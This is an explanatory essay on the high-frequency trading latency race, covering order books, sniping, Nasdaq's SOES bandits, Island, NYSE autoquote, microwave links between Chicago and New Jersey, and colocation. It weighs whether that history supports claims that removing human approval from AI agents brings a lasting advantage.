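# The speed race in high-frequency trading as a precedent for machine-speed advantage

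## How an exchange turns a time difference into money

High-frequency trading (HFT) is the buying and selling of shares, futures and currencies by automated programs that respond to the market in a tiny fraction of a second and seldom hold what they buy for long. HFT firms trade with their own money. HFT makes up about half of all trading on many of the world's most important markets, according to Donald MacKenzie's *Just how fast?* (2019).

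In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled the large majority of transactions, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). Programs have since taken over in nearly every major market, and their owners compete over latency, the delay between a signal and the response to it. They first measured latency in milliseconds (thousandths of a second), then in microseconds (millionths), and some now measure it in nanoseconds (billionths). The episode has become a precedent in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because firms took people out of a decision and then found that very small differences in time were worth a great deal of money.

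Being early has no price of its own, though. It pays on an exchange because of the way exchanges match buyers with sellers.

### The order book

Most exchanges run a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Each limit order specifies a security, a direction, a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept. An order that cannot trade immediately waits in the book until it matches an incoming order or its owner cancels it. Here is a small invented book for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

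| Side | Price | Shares | Owner | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.03 | 1,000 | a bank | 10:00:01 |
| Sell | $100.02 | 500 | market maker M | 10:00:02 |
| Sell | $100.02 | 300 | pension fund P | 10:00:05 |
| Buy | $100.00 | 500 | market maker M | 10:00:02 |
| Buy | $99.99 | 800 | a private investor | 10:00:03 |

Suppose an investor now sends an order to buy 600 shares at up to $100.02. The exchange matches it with the cheapest offers, which are M's and P's, both at $100.02. M's order arrived three seconds earlier, so M sells all 500 of its shares and P sells only 100. Under this rule, called price-time priority, the best price trades first and, at equal prices, the earliest order trades first.

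The bid-ask spread is the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, here two cents. If the fund is worth about $100.01, halfway between the two, an investor who buys immediately pays a cent too much per share and one who sells immediately gets a cent too little, so each pays half the spread. That money goes to the market maker, a trader who posts offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference. If market maker M sells 500 shares at $100.02 to one investor and buys 500 at $100.00 from another, it makes $10 without any opinion about where the price is going.

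The tick, the smallest price step an exchange allows, is one cent in this book, as it is for US shares priced at a dollar or more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted a half-cent tick for some of those shares in September 2024, but its *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) delayed compliance until November 2027. The tick makes speed more important because it limits competition on price. A rival willing to sell at $100.015 cannot quote that price, so it must either give up a whole cent or join the queue at $100.02 behind M and P, where only arrival time determines priority.

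### A race for eight dollars

A standing offer stays in force until its owner's cancellation reaches the exchange. If public news changes the fund's value before then, the offer becomes a stale quote, and anyone may trade against it.

News about US share prices often comes from Chicago, where futures on share indices trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). These futures are contracts to buy or sell at a later date at a price agreed today. MacKenzie notes that their prices often move a fraction of a second before those of the underlying shares. The shares trade in data centres in northern New Jersey, about 1,200 kilometres from Chicago, and even light needs about four milliseconds to cover that distance.

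Suppose a large purchase in Chicago lifts the futures price, so the fund is now worth $100.03. The new price is public, and every firm with a link to Chicago can work out the fund's new value. In New Jersey, 800 shares are still on offer at $100.02.

Two HFT firms, F and G, receive the signal at practically the same moment. Each firm's program sends an order to buy all 800 shares at $100.02, with an instruction to cancel any part that cannot trade immediately. M's program sends a cancellation. The pension fund has no fast program and does nothing.

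F's order reaches the exchange first and buys the 800 shares. G's order arrives six microseconds later, when no shares are left at its price, so the exchange returns it unfilled. M's cancellation arrives three microseconds after that, and the exchange notifies M that it was too late. F now owns shares worth $8 more than it paid for them. M is $5 worse off and the pension fund $3. G has earned nothing, although it read the same signal as F and drew the same conclusion.

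Traders call this sniping, or picking off. Economists call it latency arbitrage, which means profiting from information everyone can see by trading against a stale quote before its owner cancels it. It differs from trading on superior knowledge, since F knew no more than G or M. Aquilina and colleagues describe such opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that capturing them is mainly a contest of speed. They call the contest a race when several firms try to take or cancel the same quote at almost the same time.

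F gets everything because the exchange handles messages one at a time, even if they arrive at the same instant. Traders' messages enter through parallel gateways, which check them. A sequencer then puts the messages for each security in a single line, and a program called the matching engine processes them in order. If two firms had identical equipment and information, one of them would still get the whole $8. In the London trading records that Aquilina and colleagues studied, the winning message in about 4% of races had arrived slightly after the first loser's, because of small random delays inside the exchange.

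Serial processing and time priority date from when people did the trading, and two shouts a tenth of a second apart were in practice simultaneous. A computer applies the same rules to any difference in arrival time it can detect, however small. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) identified the combination of serial processing and time priority as the source of the problem and proposed that exchanges collect orders over a short interval and match them together.

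The reward in this example is a rank-based payoff, which depends on finishing ahead of others and not on how far ahead. F would still have earned $8 if it had led by a single microsecond, and G would still have earned nothing if it had been six milliseconds behind instead of six microseconds. If both firms bought equipment ten times as fast, the stale quote would disappear sooner, but the winner would still collect $8. A firm that buys faster equipment is paying for relative latency, its place in the order of speed, and it loses that place as soon as a rival buys something faster.

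Eight dollars is, if anything, high for a single race. The average race in London was worth about £2, and NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a summary of the same research, gives a count of about 71,000 races a day in the shares of 350 companies. The money comes first from whoever posted the quote. M has just lost half of the $10 it made on its earlier round trip. A market maker that expects such losses will ask for a wider spread, which passes part of the cost on to investors who have never heard of the race.

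Outsiders could not easily see any of this, because the public record of the trade shows only that F bought 800 shares. It omits G's failed order and M's failed cancellation. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) observes that the public data feed shows the winners of races but understates how much competition there was.

### From a blink to a nanosecond

A person takes far longer than six microseconds to react. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly 1,469 adults pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for delays in the screen and mouse. Noticing the shape took about 131 milliseconds of that. The task required no judgement, so a trader who has to read a price, decide and then act will need longer.

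The table sets that figure beside the durations that matter on an exchange. The last column stretches time until a microsecond lasts a second.

| Duration | What takes that long | How far light travels meanwhile | If a microsecond lasted a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 milliseconds | a person presses a button on seeing a shape | more than one and a half times round the Earth | two and a half days |
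| 1 millisecond | a radio signal covers a quarter of the way from Chicago to New Jersey | 300 km, nearly New York to Washington | 17 minutes |
| 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds | a price travels from one US trading venue to another | 60 to 90 km, an hour's drive | 3 to 5 minutes |
| 29 microseconds | a typical short gap between two events in an order book | about 9 km, a two-hour walk | 29 seconds |
| 5 microseconds | the fastest HFT response in 2011 | 1.5 km, a twenty-minute walk | 5 seconds |
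| 84 nanoseconds | the fastest HFT response in 2018 | 25 metres, a short swimming pool | under a tenth of a second |
| 1 nanosecond | light crosses a school ruler | 30 cm | a thousandth of a second |

Both response times come from MacKenzie. One is an answer he got when he first asked people in the business, and the other is from data that Eurex, a large European futures exchange, released in 2018. The travel time between venues comes from *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026), a study of US price quotes from 2017. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* found the 29-microsecond regularity in every security it examined and connected it with the time an order needs to reach the exchange and appear on the data feed.

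Marginal Revolution's *More on High Frequency Trading and Liquidity* (2011) quotes a speech by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who put the lower limit for executing a trade at around 10 microseconds. At that speed, a trader could in principle execute some 40,000 trades, one after another, in the blink of an eye.

Very short times are easier to grasp as the distance a signal can travel in them. Grace Hopper, a US naval officer and computer scientist, used to hold up a piece of wire about a foot long to show audiences a nanosecond, as a man who saw her do it in 1974 recalls in Missouri S&T (2015). Such small lengths now matter commercially to trading firms, which rent space for their servers inside the exchange's data centre (colocation). According to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight* (2015), the exchanges measure the cables to make sure that no firm's is a few feet shorter than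 another's. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports that each message in the CME's data feed is timestamped in nanoseconds.

### Faster than a person, faster than a program

"Speed advantage" covers both replacing a person with a program and replacing a program with a slightly faster one, two changes that have little in common.

If M, the market maker in the example, were a person at a screen, that person would need at least a fifth of a second to react to a price change in Chicago, but the race over the stale quote would end after a few microseconds. A program cuts the reaction time by a factor of tens of thousands. It also has advantages unrelated to speed, since it can quote hundreds of securities at once, does not tire, and draws no salary. Any or all of these differences may explain why automated market makers displaced human ones.

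Now suppose that M runs a program that responds in 5 microseconds and pays to cut that to 84 nanoseconds. The old program had already removed more than 99.99% of the human delay. The new one saves less than 5 microseconds more, which no investor would notice and which doesn't change how many securities M can quote. The saving is worth money only because F and G have similar response times.

A finding that the fastest HFT firms earn more than slower HFT firms does not show what firms gain by taking people out of the decision to send each order, because every firm in the sample has already done so. Firms must automate that decision to compete in a race over microseconds, so doing it gives none of the competitors a lead over the others.

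Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic markets clearly reduced the cost of trading, but they treat latency arbitrage as a tax on trading. They also note that most of the fall in costs appears to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. The timing alone does not prove what caused the fall, but it does mean that nobody can credit the nanosecond race with cheaper trading simply because both involve fast computers.

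The profits of fast trading firms are not enough to show that whoever first lets AI agents (AI systems that take actions over several steps without approval of each one) act without human approval will win in other fields. The argument that they will tends to rest on the claims that trading firms that took people out of the loop beat those that did not, and that tiny leads proved decisive. For the conclusion to follow, the history would have to show that firms that automated early earned more than those that waited, and kept the difference after the others caught up. A gain that lasts only until rivals copy it gives firms a reason to automate at some point, but gives the first one no lasting lead. The gain would also have to come from removing human approval, and not from cheaper labour or wider coverage that a firm could have had with the approval still in place. Small leads would have to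 be valuable in settings without price-time priority, because six microseconds were worth $8 to F only under a rule that gave everything to the earliest order. Finally, the profits would have to outweigh the losses from mistakes that a person, given a few seconds to look, would have stopped.

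## Machines replace human traders, 1980s to 2009

Until the 1990s, anyone who bought or sold US shares almost always dealt with a person. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), that person was a specialist, who ran the auction in a particular company's shares from a post on the trading floor. On Nasdaq, where many of the new technology companies listed, it was one of several competing dealers, who posted prices on a shared screen and traded by telephone. *Trading at the Speed of Light*, MacKenzie's 2021 history of the change, starts on Broad Street in Manhattan, at an NYSE building that was "crammed with human traders" throughout the twentieth century. Much of what replaced them began at 50 Broad Street, an ordinary office block a couple of minutes' walk south.

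### Fast fingers against slow dealers

Nasdaq had a speed race before it had trading programs. In 1984 its dealers set up the Small Order Execution System (SOES) to save labour. It let retail brokers fill customers' orders electronically at a dealer's quoted price. When share prices collapsed in October 1987, some dealers stopped processing SOES orders, and the SEC then pressed Nasdaq to make the quotes binding. From the end of June 1988, a dealer had to honour its quote for up to 1,000 shares in the most heavily traded stocks.

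The SEC intended the rule to help small investors, but day traders found another use for it, as *Insurgent capitalism* (MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra, 2014) recounts. In most stocks, one dealer followed the market closely and changed its price before the others did. By watching the screen more intently than a slower dealer's staff, a trader could buy at that dealer's old price through SOES and sell at the new one shortly afterwards. By the mid-1990s more than 2,000 people were doing this full time, many of them in and around Broad Street. The dealers called them SOES bandits. One dealer's employee was so angry that he crossed the street and leapt at a trader in the offices of Datek, a leading bandit firm, where another trader stabbed him in the shoulder with a letter opener.

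This was sniping by hand. It worked because a computer filled the order immediately, but a person at the dealer still had to notice that the price was out of date and change it. Slowness cost the dealers money only because their quotes were binding. To sell what they had bought, the bandits often had to use SelectNet, another Nasdaq system, where dealers could ignore them or take as long as they liked to respond.

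Investors objected more to the dealers' wide spreads than to their slowness. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers in many Nasdaq stocks avoided quoting odd eighths of a dollar. US share prices still moved in eighths, so this habit kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar when it could have been an eighth. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again paid $250 in spread instead of $125. The dealers eventually paid a reported $910 million to settle claims against them.

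### Island

Josh Levine, a programmer, and Jeffrey Citron, a trader who had started as a clerk at Datek, wrote software for the bandits. They noticed that one user often wanted to sell at the price another wanted to pay, but the two could not trade with each other because the dealers rarely let customers deal inside the spread. In February 1996 they launched Island, an electronic limit order book that matched these users directly.

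Island charged less, quoted prices in smaller steps and responded faster than its competitors, so it is hard to say which advantage won it customers. Its price steps were 1/256 of a dollar, or about 0.4 cents. It charged a trader who took a standing offer a quarter of a cent per share and paid the trader who had posted the offer a tenth of a cent per share. Levine ran it on ordinary PCs and refused to buy hardware that cost more than about $4,000. A user in the New York area got a response in around two milliseconds, while a response on Instinet, an older electronic system for large institutions, could take two seconds.

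Island was also easier for programs to use than earlier systems. Nasdaq had originally banned direct connections to its users' computers, and for one of his early products Levine had to write code that imitated a line printer to get the data. Island sent out every displayed order and cancellation in a form that software could read, and Levine posted instructions for connecting to it on his website.

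A program could then do a market maker's job. A market maker's main fear is being "run over", or left holding shares when the price moves against it. A program that can cancel its quotes in milliseconds faces less of this risk, so it can quote a narrower spread. Dave Cummings, who founded the automated trading firm Tradebot, complained to Archipelago, one of Island's rivals, that he could not manage the risk on a system that took a second or two to process a cancellation. Because Tradebot had no dealers' salaries to pay, his complaint is fairly direct evidence that speed mattered in its own right, though it comes from one customer and concerns delays of seconds.

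In February 1998 Island had four employees and handled 4% of the trading in Nasdaq shares, while dealers handled 78%. Four years later Island's share was 9.6%, not far behind Instinet's 12%. Instinet bought Island in 2002, and Nasdaq bought the combined business in 2005. As a result, Nasdaq eventually ran on a much-rewritten version of the code Levine had written for Island to bypass it.

### The floor loses its business

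US exchanges cut the tick from an eighth to a sixteenth of a dollar in 1997, and early in 2001 they moved to decimal prices with a one-cent tick. A spread cannot be narrower than the tick, so the smallest possible spread fell from 6.25 cents to one. The number of shares on offer at the best price also fell sharply, because orders that once queued at a single price could now be placed at several.

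That gave programs a second use, splitting large orders into small ones. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2007), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, describe how a pension fund that wanted 30,000 shares of IBM might once have hired a floor broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a few at a time through the day to avoid pushing up the price. A program could do the same for less. In an average large NYSE stock, electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) rose from about 35 a minute at the start of 2001 to about 250 a minute at the end of 2005.

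The SEC then changed the rules on where orders could trade with Regulation NMS, which it adopted in 2005 and brought into force in stages up to 2007. Its best-known provision bars a trading venue from filling an order at a price worse than the best one displayed at another venue. The provision protects only quotes that a computer can trade against immediately, which excluded quotes that specialists handled by hand. Any new electronic venue, however small or obscure, now had a claim on orders from the whole market when it displayed the best price.

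An industry figure quoted by Markets Media says the Nasdaq collusion case and a later scandal over NYSE specialists also hastened automation, because regulators found a program's records much easier to check than a human trader's conduct.

The table gives the shares of trading before and after. The figures for the NYSE as a whole and for Europe come from Foresight's *Electronic trading and market structure*, a review Albert Menkveld wrote for the UK government in 2011. The HFT figures are a consultancy's estimates.

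| Share of trading | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE specialists, in volume on the NYSE | about 16% (January 1999) | 2.5% (May 2007) |
| The NYSE, in the shares listed on it | 80% (January 2003) | about 25% (January 2011) |
| Island, in Nasdaq shares | 4% (February 1998) | 9.6% (February 2002) |
| Three new electronic venues in Europe | none (start of 2007) | 20% (January 2011) |
| HFT firms, in US shares | 21% (2005) | 61% (2009) |

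The specialists had lost most of their business by the middle of 2007, when HFT was still growing quickly. Specialists had a duty to keep buying when everybody else was selling, but the firms that replaced them had no such duty.

### Automatic quotes in New York, 2003

Trading costs fell as automation rose, but this is weak evidence that one caused the other, since so much else changed in the same years. Hendershott and his co-authors found a way to isolate the effect of automation, using a change at the NYSE in 2003. Until then, clerks on the exchange floor typed in the changes to each stock's best buying and selling prices, working continuously from open to close and barely keeping up. If a change came from an electronic order and nobody had published it within 30 seconds, the system published it automatically. The exchange then introduced autoquote, software that published every change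 immediately. It switched six large stocks over on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others during the next two months, and all the rest by 27 May.

Because automatic quoting (autoquote) reached stocks at different times, Hendershott and colleagues could compare stocks that already had it with stocks that did not yet have it, so a general rise in the market would not distort the result. They followed 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. They could not see which orders came from programs, so they counted electronic messages relative to the dollar value traded. In the most active fifth of stocks, message traffic rose by about 50% as autoquote arrived.

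Spreads in large stocks narrowed, mostly because of lower adverse selection, the loss a market maker suffers when the price moves against it just after a trade. In the largest fifth of stocks, a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading reduced this part of the cost by about 1.2 basis points, when half the spread averaged 3.62. On a $10,000 trade, that is $1.20 out of $3.62. Smaller stocks showed no significant effect, but most of them switched on the last day, which left little to compare them with. The published article kept the main conclusion, judging by the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011).

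Market makers' income rose, although the economists had expected programs to compete it away. Their losses fell by more than the spread did, and market makers kept the difference. The specialists took part in a smaller share of trades in the largest stocks, so the gain probably went to others. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that good algorithms took time and money to build and that few firms had them yet. Firms that automated early therefore probably earned more for a while, but the data don't identify individual firms, so they cannot show how long any of them stayed ahead.

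Autoquote removed a delay of up to 30 seconds, which is five million times the six microseconds that separated F from G in the race over the stale quote. The study is good evidence about replacing a clerk with a program, but it has no bearing on what a few microseconds are worth.

### A fast market maker arrives in Amsterdam

In April 2007 Chi-X, a new electronic exchange, began trading the main Dutch shares in competition with Euronext, the established exchange. A former Island programmer had written Chi-X's matching engine. *High frequency trading and the new market makers* (Menkveld, 2013) tracked one large HFT firm that traded on both exchanges. The firm took part in 64.4% of all trades on Chi-X and 8.1% of those on Euronext. Because Euronext was much bigger, the firm's own trades were split about evenly between the two. In four out of five of its trades, the firm had posted the quote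 and another trader had accepted it.

The firm worked like a traditional market maker, but faster, earning the spread and losing money on the shares it held between trades. It traded 1,397 times a day in an average Dutch index stock, at a gross profit of €0.88 a trade, or roughly €1,230 per stock per day. Positions held for less than five seconds made money from price movements, while longer ones lost more than twice what the short ones made. The firm benefited a good deal from selling shares quickly, and having two exchanges made that easier.

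Investors gained as well. The spread on the Dutch shares fell by about 30% relative to Belgian shares that did not yet trade on Chi-X, according to Foresight. Chi-X came with its own clearing house, the body that settles trades, and the resulting price war halved clearing fees within a year. Euronext cut its trading fees and made its system much faster.

Euronext was already electronic, however, so this was not a case of machines replacing a trading floor. In 2007 a rival exchange arrived with lower fees and a faster system, together with a firm that could use both. Menkveld argues that the exchange and the firm depended on each other, since the exchange needed someone to post quotes and the firm needed low fees and quick cancellations. The comparison with Belgium measures their joint effect, so we can't tell from it whether a slower market maker on an exchange with equally low fees would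 have narrowed the spread by nearly as much.

### What made trading cheaper

Over the longer run, the biggest savings had little to do with fast trading. For most of the twentieth century, the spread on shares in the Dow Jones index was around 0.80% of the price, and it began to fall only in the 1990s. Brokers' commissions had risen to about 0.80% by mid-century and were down to 0.15% by the end of the century, a difference of $65 on a $10,000 trade. Commissions started falling in the late 1970s, soon after the US abolished fixed commissions in 1975 and long before programs made markets.

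In the decade after decimal prices arrived, the average spread on S&P 500 shares halved again, from about 2.5 cents to 1.25, and the number of shares available at the best price more than doubled. The narrower spread saved about $1.40 for someone buying $10,000 worth of a $46 share. An investor would have noticed the saving from the earlier fall in spreads but probably not this one, although it still adds up to a lot of money over billions of trades.

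Several causes of the later fall were unrelated to reaction speed. One was the smaller tick, since no program could have offered a spread of 2.5 cents while the tick was 6.25 cents. On Nasdaq, part of investors' savings came from the end of a practice that economists and prosecutors exposed, in which dealers avoided odd-eighth prices to take an extra eighth of a dollar. Labour costs must have mattered too, since four people could run a market with 4% of Nasdaq's trading, but neither study measures them separately.

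Competition between exchanges is a harder case because it depended on automation. When traders had to telephone a broker to find a price, they had a reason to use the exchange everyone else used, and a new exchange could hardly get started. A computer can check a dozen exchanges at once, which makes it easier for new ones to compete. But this benefit comes from automation itself, and would exist even if every computer took a tenth of a second to respond.

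Speed seems to explain the fall in adverse selection after autoquote, since Hendershott and colleagues suspect that algorithms replaced stale quotes that a person would have left standing. So speed helped make trading cheaper at a time when delays were long enough for a person to notice. That fits with Aquilina and colleagues, who date most of the fall in costs to before the microsecond race.

### Where people stayed

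Trading in large blocks of shares was hard to automate. In June 2003 the NYSE started publishing firm "liquidity quotes" for big orders, typically at least 15,000 shares, that a buyer or seller could accept electronically. It ended them in July 2005, after only a handful of large orders had used them. Traders could usually get a better price "upstairs", where brokers negotiate big trades privately. Anyone who displays a large order alerts the whole market to the coming trade, whereas a broker can approach only the people likely to want the shares. Programs took some of this business by splitting large orders into small ones.

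Human traders also kept much of the bond market. In *Click or Call?*, Hendershott and Madhavan (2011) studied corporate bond trades from January 2010 to April 2011, when investors could use an electronic auction but could still ask dealers one by one for a price. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) still counts dealer markets of this kind, where prices come from search and bargaining, among the main ways of trading. A company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds outstanding. Many of those bonds go days without a trade, so an order book for one of them would be empty most of the time. Someone has to find a counterparty, or buy the bond and hold it until a buyer turns up. A dealer who quotes a price only when asked also leaves no standing offer that a faster trader could take once it is out of date.

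## Cables, microwave towers and server space, 2007 to 2014

By 2011 the fastest trading programs could respond to a price in about five microseconds, but the price took several thousand microseconds to travel from Chicago to New Jersey. A firm racing other automated firms to a stale quote could save far more time by shortening that journey than by speeding up its program. Firms therefore invested in cables, radio towers and space inside the exchanges' buildings.

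### Why radio beats glass

Light covers 1,000 km in about 3.3 milliseconds in air and about 4.9 milliseconds in optical fibre, because it travels about a third more slowly in glass. Radio waves travel through air as fast as light does, so a signal sent along a straight chain of radio towers arrives about 1.6 milliseconds sooner per 1,000 km than one sent through even a perfectly straight cable.

The CME's index futures trade on computers in Aurora, west of Chicago, and Nasdaq matches its orders in Carteret, New Jersey. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) puts the distance between them at 1,179 km, which light covers in 3.93 milliseconds. Light in a straight fibre would take about 5.8 milliseconds. Signals in the real cables took longer because the routes weren't straight. One cable from the mid-1980s followed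 railway lines and dipped south to Pittsburgh, which made it about 300 miles longer than a straight line, according to *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016). The detour added about 2.4 milliseconds at the speed of light in glass.

| Link between Chicago and New Jersey | One-way time |
|---|---|
| Older fibre, the fastest link until August 2010 | 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds |
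| Spread Networks cable, from August 2010 | 6.65 milliseconds |
| A perfectly straight fibre, which nobody has built | about 5.8 milliseconds |
| Microwave networks, 2011 and 2012 | 4.2 to 5.2 milliseconds |
| Light in a straight line through air | 3.93 milliseconds |

The real cables look slightly faster than they would from Aurora, because their times are measured from a building in central Chicago about 60 km closer to New Jersey.

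### The $300 million cable

Spread Networks, a telecommunications company, laid a new cable through the Appalachian Mountains and opened it in August 2010. At 825 miles, it was the most direct fibre route between Chicago and New York, and it saved at least 0.6 milliseconds over the older fibre. According to press reports, it cost about $300 million, or up to half a million dollars for each microsecond saved. A trading firm that leased a fibre in the cable also had to pay for the equipment that sends light down it.

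Microwave radio, a much older technology, overtook the cable. AT&T had linked New York and Chicago by microwave in 1949, with a chain of 34 radio hops that carried telephone calls and television. Microwave carries far less data than fibre. Laughlin and colleagues calculated that 15 microwave networks on the route had a combined capacity of about 3.4 gigabits a second, while a fibre route could carry terabits. But traders didn't need much capacity, because the price changes in Chicago that set off trading in New Jersey averaged about one bit of information a second, not far from the rate of Edison's stock ticker.

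The first application for a microwave licence on the route dates from 22 September 2010, a few weeks after the cable opened. Shkilko and Sokolov say the first network was working by the end of that year, while Laughlin and colleagues estimate early 2011. The cable, the most expensive link in the business, was therefore the fastest for about half a year.

Few owners talked about their networks, so Laughlin and colleagues reconstructed them from public licence records. The licences were usually held by companies that existed to hide who was using the route. By September 2012, 15 complete routes had licences or applications for them.

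Microwave links run in straight lines between dishes, and because the Earth curves, towers about 100 metres high can be at most 70 km apart on flat ground. A route from Chicago to New Jersey therefore needs around 20 hops. Each radio adds a short delay as it relays the signal. Ordinary radios in 2010 added tens to thousands of microseconds, because their makers had designed them to be cheap and reliable. Manufacturers then built faster ones for traders. A network's extra delay, compared with light travelling in a straight line, is the number of hops multiplied by the delay at each radio, plus the extra distance divided by the speed of light.

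The next table shows this calculation for three of the networks, assuming a delay of 10 microseconds per radio and a construction cost of $250,000 per hop, the top of the range that Laughlin and colleagues give.

| Network | Hops | Extra distance | Lost in radios | Lost in distance | Total lost | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson Microwave | 20 | 9 km | 200 microseconds | 30 microseconds | 230 microseconds | $5 million |
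| Webline Holdings | 32 | 14 km | 320 microseconds | 47 microseconds | 367 microseconds | $8 million |
| SW Networks | 77 | 150 km | 770 microseconds | 500 microseconds | 1,270 microseconds | $19 million |

The fastest network was one of the cheapest, because its owner had planned better and a straight route with few towers saves both time and money. Jefferson Microwave could deliver the same news more than two milliseconds sooner than the Spread cable, for about a sixtieth of the price.

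Fibre was still useful because it carries more data than microwave, works in the rain, and crosses oceans, where nobody can put up a line of towers. Laughlin and colleagues mention a planned cable between New York and London, at about $300 million, that would save 6 milliseconds. The Spread cable went to Zayo, a fibre company, which agreed in November 2017 to pay $127 million in cash for the business. According to Capacity Media's *zayo group to buy spread networks for 127m*, Spread had more than 60 customers at the time but was using less than a quarter of its 432 fibres. Fierce Network's *Zayo gets New York-to-Chicago low-latency route with $127M Spread Networks deal* put Spread's revenue at $22.8 million a year.

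The sale price was less than half the estimated cost of building the cable. The owners may not have lost money, since they had collected fees for seven years and the financial world paid high prices early on, according to Telecom Ramblings' *Spread Networks Gets Bought Out By Zayo* (2017). But the sale shows how quickly a lead in speed can lose its value, since the cable was as fast in 2017 as on the day it opened.

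### Three milliseconds in two years

To check whether anyone was trading on the licensed radio routes, Laughlin and colleagues timed market activity over 558 trading days, from April 2010 to August 2012. They picked out every millisecond in which a trade changed the price of the E-mini, the CME's main future on the S&P 500. They then counted how many shares of SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks the same index, traders added to or removed from the order book in New Jersey each millisecond.

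On a typical day in February 2012, a price rise in Chicago set off a burst of activity in New Jersey about seven milliseconds later. During one millisecond of that burst, traders removed about 400 SPY shares from the sell side of Nasdaq's book and added about 400 to the buy side. Snipers bought some of the shares that had been on offer, and other sellers cancelled their offers in time.

In the spring of 2010, markets in New Jersey showed no clear reaction to a price change in Chicago until seven milliseconds later. By August 2012, the first reactions came after three to four milliseconds. The timing of this drop of about three milliseconds is consistent with when the cable and the microwave networks came into use.

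From early 2012, some of the reaction in New Jersey came less than 3.93 milliseconds after the trade in Chicago, sooner than any signal could have arrived. Laughlin and colleagues suggest that programs had begun to predict price changes, for example from a growing imbalance between buyers and sellers of the futures contract. Alternatively, firms may have sent orders to both places, timed to arrive together. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

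Laughlin and colleagues also roughly estimated what the speed was worth. About 15% of SPY trading over the period, some 20 billion shares, was extra volume that followed a price change in Chicago. The smallest price move in the futures contract corresponds to 2.5 cents on a SPY share, so traders could have earned about $500 million from SPY alone, assuming they kept the whole 2.5 cents on every share. The cable and the microwave networks together cost more than $500 million, including five years of running costs for the towers. As a group, the firms may therefore have spent about as much on speed as they could earn from this one fund, though they could also have earned money trading other shares.

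*When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) counts faster reactions to news as a benefit, because prices reflect information sooner, but weighs this against the arms race among companies selling ever more expensive links. On this route, share prices in New Jersey became accurate three milliseconds earlier, a benefit that probably only traders could use.

### Server space and direct feeds

A fast link to New Jersey is of little use if the firm's computer is across town from the exchange's. An extra 10 km of fibre adds 49 microseconds each way, and a delay several times shorter is enough to lose a race, so firms pay for colocation. *Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues, 2013), a study of the Stockholm exchange, describes a colocation package of a locked cage for the server, electricity, maintenance, security and a direct connection to the matching engine and its data.

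Firms also pay US exchanges for direct data feeds. The exchanges send their quotes to a public consolidated feed as well, which works out the best prices across all the exchanges and publishes them. *Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026) cites a study by Bartlett and McCrary that found an average delay of 1,128 microseconds on the public feed in 2015 and 2016. A direct feed took tens of microseconds. A firm with direct feeds from every exchange could work out the best price in the market about a millisecond before it became public.

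Bartlett and McCrary found that the public feed showed the right price 97% of the time. The total gain from the other 3% was only $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trading, or about four cents on a $10,000 trade. The public feed has since become faster. Most of the value of a direct feed probably comes from keeping up with other firms that have one. A firm that relied on the public feed would arrive a millisecond late to races that last a few microseconds.

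The exchange earns the fees for all this. According to Brogaard and colleagues, it caters to the fastest firms because they send many orders, which bring in revenue, and because their quotes reflect news early, which draws other investors to the exchange. The exchange can also take a share of the profits that speed brings by charging more for faster connections.

Stockholm's exchange introduced colocation in 2010 and added a faster "premium" connection in March 2011. In September 2012 it added an even faster one, which the exchange said cut the time between sending an order and getting a confirmation by more than 20%. Because firms were paying to be faster than each other, a firm that had bought the best connection in 2011 had to pay the exchange again in 2012 to keep its place.

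### What the Stockholm upgrade changed

Brogaard and colleagues knew which connection each trading account used, so they could compare fast and slow traders without guessing who was fast. In October 2012, 58 of the 170 accounts active in Stockholm's 30 largest shares were colocated. These 58 did 41% of the trading and sent more than 80% of the orders and cancellations. Accounts with the fastest connection sent about 55 messages for every trade, compared with six for accounts that were not colocated.

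Speed helped these traders take advantage of other people's stale quotes and avoid leaving stale quotes of their own. Five seconds after a colocated trader bought at someone else's price, the share was worth 0.47 basis points more than the trader had paid, or 47 cents on a $10,000 trade. A slower trader who did the same was down more than 40 cents. When other people traded against their quotes, colocated traders were still 13 cents ahead after five minutes, while slower traders had lost 65 cents. Colocated firms may also have had better programs, but the gap remained when Brogaard and colleagues looked only at automated trading by firms for their own accounts.

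By 3 December 2012, 19 of the 58 colocated accounts had the fastest connection. Another 22 had kept the premium service, so slightly under half of the accounts already paying for extra speed had upgraded.

Brogaard and colleagues compared the four weeks before the September upgrade with four weeks in October and found that the accounts that upgraded became better market makers. They lost less to adverse selection, supplied a larger share of the quotes that others traded against, and were willing to hold more shares before they stopped quoting. Colocated accounts that did not upgrade took a larger share of the trading against other people's quotes. Traders outside the building lost more to adverse selection than before. Across the market, spreads narrowed and more shares were on offer.

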